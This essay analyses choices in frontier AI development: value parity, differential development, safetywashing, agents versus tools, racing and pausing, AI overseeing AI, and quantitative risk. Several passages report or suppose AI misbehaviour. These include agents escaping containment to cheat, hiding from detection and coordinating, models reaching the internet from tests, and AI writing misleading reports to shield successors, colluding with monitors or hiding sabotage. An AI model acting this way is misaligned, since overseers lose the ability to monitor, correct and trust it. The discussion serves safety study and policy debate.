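The example treats every benefit and harm as a number on one scale. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle whether an AI system is safe, because the people it affects value different things and may not share a standard for comparing those things.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a laboratory can improve its model either at finding new drugs or at giving legal advice to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and that after careful thought its staff consider neither project better. If the projects were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly larger number of promising drugs, should make it the better choice. But the staff may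 still find neither better, in which case, the argument goes, the projects were not equal to begin with.

Chang developed the idea for a single person or authority making a choice. Dobbe and colleagues extend it to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. They distinguish uncertainty about a standard from the absence of one. A system might learn from data a settled user preference that developers don't know, but it can't learn what an acceptable system would be if people have not yet agreed on that. Developers should therefore create ways for affected people to object while a design can still change, and treat those objections as information about what is wrong with it.

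Critics of parity offer a simpler explanation. In 1997 the philosopher John Broome argued that such cases may only reflect vagueness in the word "better". One more hair doesn't settle whether a balding man is bald, and one more drug may not settle which project is better, but that doesn't prove there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The difference matters in practice because more precise definitions can sometimes reduce vagueness but would not remove parity.

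Others worry that someone who won't rank options can end up worse off. Suppose the staff begin with the improved drug project, swap it for the legal project because neither is better, and then swap that for the original drug project for the same reason. They now have a worse version of the project they started with. Defenders of parity can reply that a sensible person remembers earlier choices and refuses the last swap.

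The extension to groups has a separate weakness. A patient may be sure that the drug project is better, while a tenant facing eviction is just as sure that the legal one is. They disagree, but neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. Deliberation may help each understand the other, but they may still need a vote or a compromise, and the result will depend on who takes part. Deliberation is also slow, and developers may have only weeks to decide, as OpenAI did with Astra.

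### Ranking capabilities by what they protect

Differential technology development offers a partial ranking that doesn't need a common scale. Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out the principle in a 2022 paper, proposing that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. A technology can reduce risk by making another one safer, by defending people against it, or by replacing it with something less dangerous. One of their examples is low-emission energy, which can replace fossil fuels. For AI, one might favour better monitoring of models, automatic repair of software, and specialised scientific tools that lack a general model's dangerous knowledge.

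Capabilities can be ranked by comparing the orders in which they might arrive. Suppose automated tools for writing cyberattacks and for patching software will both exist by 2030. If the attack tools arrive two years earlier, hospitals will be badly exposed for two years, which they would avoid if patching came first. Someone can prefer to have patching first without deciding how many hours of saved work would make up for a break-in, because society ends up with both capabilities either way. The comparison is harder if delaying a dangerous capability also delays a medicine, because the benefits then differ and must be weighed.

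Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for other things. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. He also wants defences that don't concentrate power. Giving a flaw-finding model to a few dozen large organisations first, as Anthropic did, fits Sandbrink and colleagues' principle well. It fits Buterin's less well because it makes everyone else depend on those organisations.

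Neither approach ranks every capability. For example, they are little help in deciding whether a better tutor is more desirable than a better translator. They also work best when people can advance one capability without advancing another, which is difficult in cybersecurity.

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared AI models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. They measured general ability by combining the scores of dozens of models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weighted combination that best captured how the models differed. Scores on many safety tests closely followed this measure, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Some tests showed a different pattern. On one that measured hazardous knowledge, for example, more able models generally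 looked more dangerous.

Suppose a new model scores 83 on a safety test, up from 70, and its general ability alone would predict 80. Only three of the 13 points gained suggest progress specific to safety. The other ten are still useful, since users benefit from a more truthful model whatever the cause. But they would probably have come anyway, and a funder who pays for them to promote differential development may mostly be paying for faster AI. This method can mislead, because companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, so safety scores can rise with general ability even if the safety work caused the improvement.

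Evidence from 2026 suggests that some important kinds of safety don't automatically improve with general ability. The more capable Astra refused forbidden hacking requests more often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning affect their training rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.27% for the later Claude Opus 4.8. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a reward, whether or not it reveals what the model is doing, and Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged the monitoring of Mythos Preview. The evidence covers only a few models, but it supports funding monitoring, because developers can lose it through a training mistake even as their models improve at almost everything else.

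## What makes a capability necessary

A capability can be desirable even if people could manage without it. Calling it necessary for some goal is a stronger claim, but that claim justifies building the capability only if the goal is worthwhile and nothing safer would achieve it.

One workable alternative is enough to refute the claim that a capability is necessary, so people argue about what counts as workable. Suppose a shop wants to settle complaints within a minute. An AI system that issues refunds by itself would do this, but so might one that drafts each refund for a clerk to approve. If the shop also won't hire more clerks, the first system may become necessary. People can make almost any capability necessary by adding speed or low cost to the goal, but then they have to defend the addition too.

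Supporters of advanced AI claim that useful AI has to plan and act on its own, that careful developers must have any capability their rivals will have, and that people need advanced AI to keep other AI safe.

### Does useful AI have to plan and act?

Long-term planning and situational awareness were both on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. In the same year, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, argued that AI could mostly do without such traits. They use the name "Property X" for a cluster that includes acting like an agent, choosing actions for their expected consequences, planning far ahead, and understanding who has power and how to influence events. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

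1. Systems with a lot of Property X are intrinsically dangerous, and become very hard to control as their other capabilities grow.
2. Systems with little of it could provide most of the benefits that people expect from advanced AI.
3. Governments can identify systems with a lot of Property X and limit their development.
4. Governments should therefore steer developers towards systems with little of it, which would give researchers more time to learn how to make the others safe.

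"Intrinsically" in the first premise means that the danger comes from the system itself, whoever operates it and wherever they use it. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so a good planner may resist shutdown and acquire money or computers. Matteucci and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, in which a system that seeks power becomes more capable and understands the world better, and so gets better at seeking power.

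In 2023 this premise rested largely on theory, but the incidents of 2026 have made it more convincing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, September 2026). Planning ability and bad behaviour don't always increase together, however. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than its weaker predecessor to break into surrounding systems, which suggests that training can change how a model that can plan tends to behave.

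The third premise has a measurement problem because Property X has no agreed definition. Matteucci and colleagues could only illustrate it with their own ratings. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as none or low, and ChatGPT as low to medium. They rated CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, as medium, and Gato, an early Google DeepMind system that could play video games and control a robot arm, as high. They expected other experts to give similar ratings but did not test this.

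Gato had a high rating but was far weaker than today's models, so a high rating alone does not make a system dangerous. Matteucci and colleagues therefore propose that regulators first look for signs of high capability, such as the computing power used in training, and check for Property X only in systems that show them. A system that scored too high would need further tests before its developer could continue. They base the proposal partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on random samples and remote surveillance because its inspectors can't check every fuel rod. The proposal would be harder to introduce now than in 2023, because the leading companies' main products can plan and act, and a strict regulator would have to start with those.

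The second premise bears most directly on necessity. Matteucci and colleagues expect AI with little Property X to speed up any task on which people have already made progress, including drug discovery, fusion power and public health monitoring. They accept that limiting Property X would be a disadvantage in long-term financial planning, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. Autonomous scientific discovery is a large exception because it seems to include the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants to build.

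Matteucci and colleagues also compare AI tools with no AI. That comparison may show that the tools are worth having, but not that they would work as fast as agents. Someone who thinks agents are necessary to cure a disease in ten years instead of thirty could accept everything they say about drug discovery. The dispute would then be about how much risk to accept for a cure twenty years sooner.

### AI services and Scientist AI

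Matteucci and colleagues draw on the engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which suggests thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single mind with goals of its own. One service might translate documents and another design machine parts. Others would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without containing a self-improving agent. Drexler treats agents as one type of product among many and argues that a generally intelligent agent would offer no compelling extra value.

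He also says that AI services would bring "ample risks". The services could help criminals, produce addictive products or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. Matteucci and colleagues add that the automated process for creating new services would have more of Property X than the services it produced. Drexler's design would keep that process at least one step away from the outside world but would not eliminate it.

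Bengio wants to build AI without agency. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked about a new drug, it might estimate a 30% chance that the drug damages the liver, but it would have no goal that one answer would serve better than another. It could also guard other systems by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

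Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block other companies' models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The safety case is progress towards using a non-agentic AI as a guard, which makes agents safer to use without making them unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence that a Scientist AI could replace agents in research.

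### The case that agents beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) makes the best-known objection to all these proposals, and predates them. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's argument that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays good routes while a person decides where to drive. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it.

Gwern's first reason for expecting agents to win is economic. A person who has to approve every action limits how fast the work can go. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work that AI could do and one hour for a person to check the result. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least an hour. A company that removes the check has no such limit. The checker may also become less useful over time, since people who rarely do a job themselves get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

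The second reason is that being able to act makes a system better at learning and thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will usually learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is a strong argument about performance but not about safety, because the option to act is also what makes an agent dangerous.

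It may also be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is intelligent and could be very effective if free to act, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. A careful owner would refuse, but Gwern points out that a plan's description may leave out its main disadvantage.

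Companies have since behaved much as Gwern predicted. By June 2026, Claude was making more than 80% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Quartz (2026), and engineers there were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a survey of 130 employees that March, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which suggests that the amount of code overstates the gain. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the website of a book warning that agents could kill everyone, likewise says that companies make agents because users want them. It adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent anyway.

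This is good evidence that agents are valuable to the companies that use them, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. The models became more intelligent as well as more independent over those two years, and the figures don't separate the two effects. An equally intelligent tool might have produced much of the gain. But a company that loses customers to a faster rival may not care whether a tool would have been good enough for society. Its goal is to keep up, and agents may well be necessary for that.

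### The argument from competition

Anthropic makes a similar argument about frontier AI as a whole. It writes in its 2026 policy that if one company paused to put safety measures in place while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

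The argument that a careful company must build a capability because its rivals will holds only if the rivals will get it soon anyway, they will be less careful with it, and the careful company does more good by staying in the race than harm by speeding it up. It also fails if the companies could agree to slow down together, because an agreement would be a safer substitute.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary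 (Fortune (2026)). If the companies' leaders mean it, they would rather slow down together than win the race, so their position isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one company's results in that case, using invented scores.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so slowing down is better when q is above one half. A company that thinks its rival will probably race should race too, but it would slow down if it could check that the rival had done so. According to Quartz, Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

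In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would achieve nothing, because each company would want to race even if it knew that the other had stopped. Only a penalty would change that. Public statements can't settle which game the companies are playing, since a company that secretly preferred to win would have good reason to sign the same letter as one that sincerely wanted both to stop.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They consider three options Anthropic had for its old promise to pause: keep it and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

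They also think Anthropic didn't follow its own argument far enough. If only strong regulation can solve the problem, the company should have pushed harder for it. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Neither would have been much of a burden, whatever its rivals did. Competition may excuse a company for building a dangerous model, but it doesn't excuse neglecting precautions that are easy to take.

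Anthropic has since done more on regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

### How soon would someone else have it?

Cybersecurity is the best test of whether rivals would soon have the same capability, because several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag the best closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the gap at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its combined measure of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

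In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model, was four months behind closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier. In April, The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had estimated the gap at 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every 5.7 months. If both figures are right, open models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. These groups used different tests and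 models, so Epoch AI's larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

A single number also hides large differences between tasks. The results below, from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
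| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-writing tasks finished in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 |

By August the gap had closed for finding flaws but was still wide for writing attacks. A company that withheld a model at that point would have done little to keep criminals from finding flaws, but it could still have made it harder for them to write attacks.

The six-month gap between Anthropic's model and open models is too short for a permanent ban by one company to work, but long enough for a temporary restriction to be useful. It is about twice the usual 90-day disclosure window, and Project Glasswing used its head start to fix a great many flaws. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the progress of open models has made the argument over restricting Anthropic's model pointless.

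The estimates support the first part of Anthropic's argument, that others will soon catch up, but they don't show when others would have built the same capabilities without a leader to follow. Followers can copy proven methods and train their models on the answers of better ones. Suppose a leader builds a capability in January and an open model matches it in July. If the open model's developers would have needed another year without the leader's example, the leader gave them the capability a year early, but the six-month gap wouldn't show this. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so racing to stay ahead of careless rivals may help those rivals become capable sooner.

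The closest rivals are also more careful than some other developers. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic could have delayed such abilities very little by holding back alone. But OpenAI also restricts access and runs filters, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The few companies in the lead therefore have a reason to cooperate and only a weak reason to hurry, since they could slow down together for up to about half a year before open models caught up with them on hacking.

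### Pausing alone, for a while

Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that this is substantial because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between about an eighth and a quarter of a typical American lead over China.

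The delay weakens the claim that no company can stop by itself, but it may have been possible because it changed so little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.

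Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

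The two disagree less than it seems, since both want some coordination with China and Lifland accepts that competition could eventually make advanced AI necessary. They disagree about whether to stop building before the negotiations or continue during them. Stopping first would make the offer more credible, but it would also reduce the lead that gives China a reason to accept. Neither has direct evidence of how China would respond.

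In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) rejects the argument that competition justifies a careful company in developing frontier AI. He urges researchers to leave, and recalls that he used to believe what he needed to believe to continue his own work. People at frontier companies have the same incentive to find the argument convincing, and their salaries and shares also depend on it. These incentives don't refute the argument, but outsiders should want better evidence for it than the companies' own judgement.

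### Using AI to make AI safe

Some people who want AI development to slow down still think advanced AI is necessary for safety, partly because researchers need capable models to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn from them.

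Advanced AI could do some safety research, monitor other AI systems faster than people can, and find software flaws before attackers do. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

An obvious objection to using AI systems to evaluate other AI systems is that people who can't tell whether an advanced system is trustworthy can't safely rely on a similar one to tell them. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may soon do much of the research behind its own risk assessments while also being good at deception, so people would have to treat much of the key evidence as suspect. A system could protect its successor from scrutiny by writing a slightly misleading report.

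One reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A programmer can test a patch without trusting whoever wrote it, and a simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof. Checking works well for much of cybersecurity but less well for the hardest safety questions, because no quick test can show that a new training method will keep a much more capable model honest. A dishonest assistant could also make a bad argument for the method look convincing.

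Another approach is to use a weaker system that people already trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. But small errors accumulate. If each check has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 82%.

Developers could also have several systems check one another. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy for people to disrupt. Using systems with different training might be one way to disrupt it. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attempts at sabotage. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attempts will get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share, a little over 5% will get past both. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so shared blind spots are likely even without collusion.

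Bengio's guard is the most direct reply to the circularity objection, because a system with no goals has no reason to deceive anyone, but people would still have to establish that it has no goals. Gwern notes that a model trained only to predict text can imitate an agent very well, and that building a safe tool might require help from another, dangerous AI. The guard could also be wrong without deceiving anyone, especially about an unfamiliar type of attack.

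Together these replies reduce the circularity but don't remove it. They work best where people can check the result using different kinds of systems. Lifland is sceptical about other cases, and calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Timing is also a problem. If AI doubles the speed of all AI research, safety researchers get twice as much done each month but have half as many months before the next dangerous capability arrives. They gain only if AI helps them more than it helps other AI researchers, or if developers deliberately hold back.

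Even if advanced AI is necessary for safety, today's models may be advanced enough. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight and thinks that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to keep them available to researchers but a weak reason to build stronger ones in the meantime, and Amodei himself uses it to argue for slowing down.

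The need for AI in defence depends partly on the argument from competition, since nobody has to defend against an AI-written attack until someone has an AI that can write one. Attackers now have one, but defenders may have simpler options than a better model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A stronger AI might help Firefox's makers find flaws sooner, but they could also deliver updates faster or keep the fixes private until the updates were ready, though either might be inconvenient for a project that develops its code in public.

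## From classified capabilities to long-term risk

Firefox's makers could reduce the harm from GLM-5.3 by delivering updates faster, without changing the model's capabilities. Judging a capability dangerous is therefore only one part of estimating its risk. The rest depends on who uses the capability, what obstacles they face and how much damage they could do. Long-term risk is the chance of very large, lasting or irreversible harm, so it also depends on whether people could recover.

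### From a verdict to an estimate

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. A fuller version separates out safeguards, includes the size of the harm, and adds up the results for all threat models:

risk = Σ P(capability) × P(harmful use) × P(safeguards fail) × size of harm

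Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. "Harmful use" includes cases where the system itself acts harmfully. The table shows the formula applied to one model's first year, with invented numbers.

| Threat model | Capability exists | Harmful use | Safeguards fail | Size of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice releases a pathogen | 50% | 1% | 10% | $1,000 billion | $500 million |
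| A gang attacks hospitals' computers | 90% | 80% | 25% | $2 billion | $360 million |
| The system sabotages its developer | 40% | 0.5% | 50% | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Total | | | | | $1,060 million |

Suppose new tests raise the estimated chance that the model can help a novice make a pathogen to 90%. The expected loss from pathogens rises to $900 million, and the total to $1,460 million. Companies that sell synthetic DNA then start screening orders properly, which cuts the chance that safeguards fail from 10% to 2%. The expected loss from pathogens falls to $180 million and the total to $740 million, which is less than before the tests, even though the model is now judged more dangerous.

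Classification directly informs only the first factor. Certainty about the capability would only double the original figure for pathogens, while an estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Classification can also affect the other factors indirectly, for example if a developer adds a filter in response or attackers notice the model because of it. When the system itself might do the harm, tests of its propensities help estimate the second factor.

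Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise company frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, rather than for risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk but points out that it is easier to evaluate. That is a good reason to keep testing capabilities, but not to treat the results as estimates of risk.

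Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly loss from cyberattacks using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Suppose 50 gangs each make four attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a yearly loss of $10 million. One AI capability can change several of these factors. A model that doubles the success rate doubles the loss to $20 million, and if easier attacks also attract 50 more gangs, the loss reaches $40 million. Because experts are unsure of these numbers, Murray and colleagues ask them for ranges and run simulations to produce a spread of possible losses.

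An expected loss in dollars doesn't show whether people could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count three permanent outcomes separately: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They divide the chance of reaching any of them into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss after a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

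Some hypothetical figures show why long-term risk should include more than sudden disasters. If a sudden catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening, and a 5% chance of becoming permanent if it did, the risk of a permanent catastrophe from this source would be 0.1%. If gradual changes added another 0.3%, an assessment that considered only sudden disasters would miss three-quarters of the total risk.

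### Automated research as an accelerator

Automated AI research matters to long-term risk mainly because it could make every other capability arrive sooner. In the table, it would raise the first factor in all three rows. Sienicki and Sienicki call it a possible "risk amplifier" and consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

Automating AI research could also bring forward defences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the overall effect depends partly on which research AI speeds up most. If AI becomes good at predicting attacks before it becomes good at helping people make weapons, faster research could make the world safer. But safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

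AI may speed up research without speeding up laws, retraining or public decisions at all. Suppose two dangerous capabilities would normally arrive 18 months apart, and preparing defences against the second takes four months of research and then 12 months of legislation and installation. The defences would be ready two months early. If AI halves the time that all research takes, the second capability arrives after nine months, but the defences still take 14. They are then five months late, even though defensive research sped up as much as the research behind the capability.

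According to the trading site Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. METR (2026) had objected that, in the company's previous report, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. The second objection is more serious, because in the example above, halving the research time was enough to make the defences late, even though human researchers could still have been doing much of the work.

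Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems undermine the research process. They advise companies to track safety research separately from capabilities research to help show whether defences are keeping up. They also want to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by helping them check.

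*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on productivity and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. The threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the overall pace of progress, and staff could stop understanding their AI systems' research well before that pace doubled.

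In June, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, warned that humans could eventually lose control of AI systems that design their own successors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

### Which combinations could lead to loss of control?

The 2022 forum post *Where are the red lines for AI?* asks what a global law against dangerous AI would have to prohibit. It rejects human-level general intelligence as the dividing line, because a system that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise a picture.

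The post suggests seven properties that could make a system more dangerous: broad capabilities, complexity, opacity, detailed knowledge of the world, strategic awareness, a tendency to change over time, and computing power. A strategically aware system recognises that it is part of its surroundings and that its plans depend on its continued operation. Some of the other properties, such as complexity and opacity, are not capabilities. These two matter because they make a system harder for people to predict.

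Sienicki and Sienicki's list for systems that act on their own overlaps with this one. Besides capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, it includes persistence, which lets a process continue, and strategic competence, which lets a system adapt when people oppose it. They also consider whether the system's behaviour departs from what its developers intended and whether the safeguards are weak.

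Neither source identifies a combination of capabilities that would certainly be enough, but their lists suggest candidates. A system with great strategic and persuasive skill might need only an audience that trusted it. One that could hack and work alone for months might need little persuasive skill, but it would need an internet connection and computers to run on. A system that did much of its developer's research might only need to hide small acts of sabotage, because the developer would already have given it access to its systems. The last possibility looks closest to current practice, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

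Hacking can contribute to a loss of control, as OpenAI's framework argues. Yet Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd and thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

The post deliberately omits access to the outside world. It compares a powerful AI system without such access to dynamite without a match, which people still consider dangerous. One commenter objected that dynamite is explosive from the start, whereas a learning system may become dangerous through long interaction with the world. That is a good reason to be careful about how developers train a system, but it doesn't show that a system is safe once it has the capability. The 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test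 environments, support the post on this point. In the formula, restricting access lowers the chance that safeguards fail and leaves the first factor unchanged.

Another commenter imagined an AI system trained to do whatever a skilled human would do next. It might solve most problems as well as people can without posing an existential threat, because it would only be trying to imitate them. Even a long list of capabilities may therefore not be enough to pose such a threat without a harmful propensity or a harmful user. The commenter considered adding agency to the list but thought it too vague, and suggested the ability to reason about consequences instead.

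The chance of a dangerous combination is hard to estimate because its parts may arrive together. For example, loss of control might require autonomy, persistence, strategic competence and a goal that conflicts with the developer's. If each has a 30% chance of appearing in a new model and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But training a model on long tasks might produce the first three together. If those three always appeared together and the conflicting goal remained independent, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, about 11 times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying every factor into a single score, because a system with no persistence would score zero even though one brief action can do lasting harm.

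### Slow harms without a threshold

People could also lose control without any system resisting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary improvements in AI could have this result without a sudden jump in capability. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
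2. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, the institutions will need people less.
3. People will then have less influence over them, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. People could eventually lose their influence permanently, and perhaps even their ability to meet basic needs.

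Workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue, and that share falls by three percentage points a year. It would halve in ten years without any single year looking like a crisis. This could happen even if every AI model released in that time passed its tests for hacking and biological weapons.

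*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from abrupt, large-scale events, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions such as fraud, manipulation and surveillance gradually weaken society until some event, which may be modest, triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. A cyberattack that costs a healthy country $2 billion might cost $200 billion if people had already lost trust in their banks and government. The harm in one row of the earlier table would then depend on what had happened in the others, so adding separate estimates would understate the total.

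The risk formula does not suit such cases well. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as involving many agents and no single defining event. Much of preventing it would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The "normal technology" view also emphasises adoption, though its supporters are much more optimistic about how well institutions will adapt.

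OpenAI's criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable could exclude gradual disempowerment until it was too late to reverse. People could still reverse each step when it happened, so a company could truthfully conclude every year that the harm did not yet qualify. California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident would probably exclude gradual disempowerment too.

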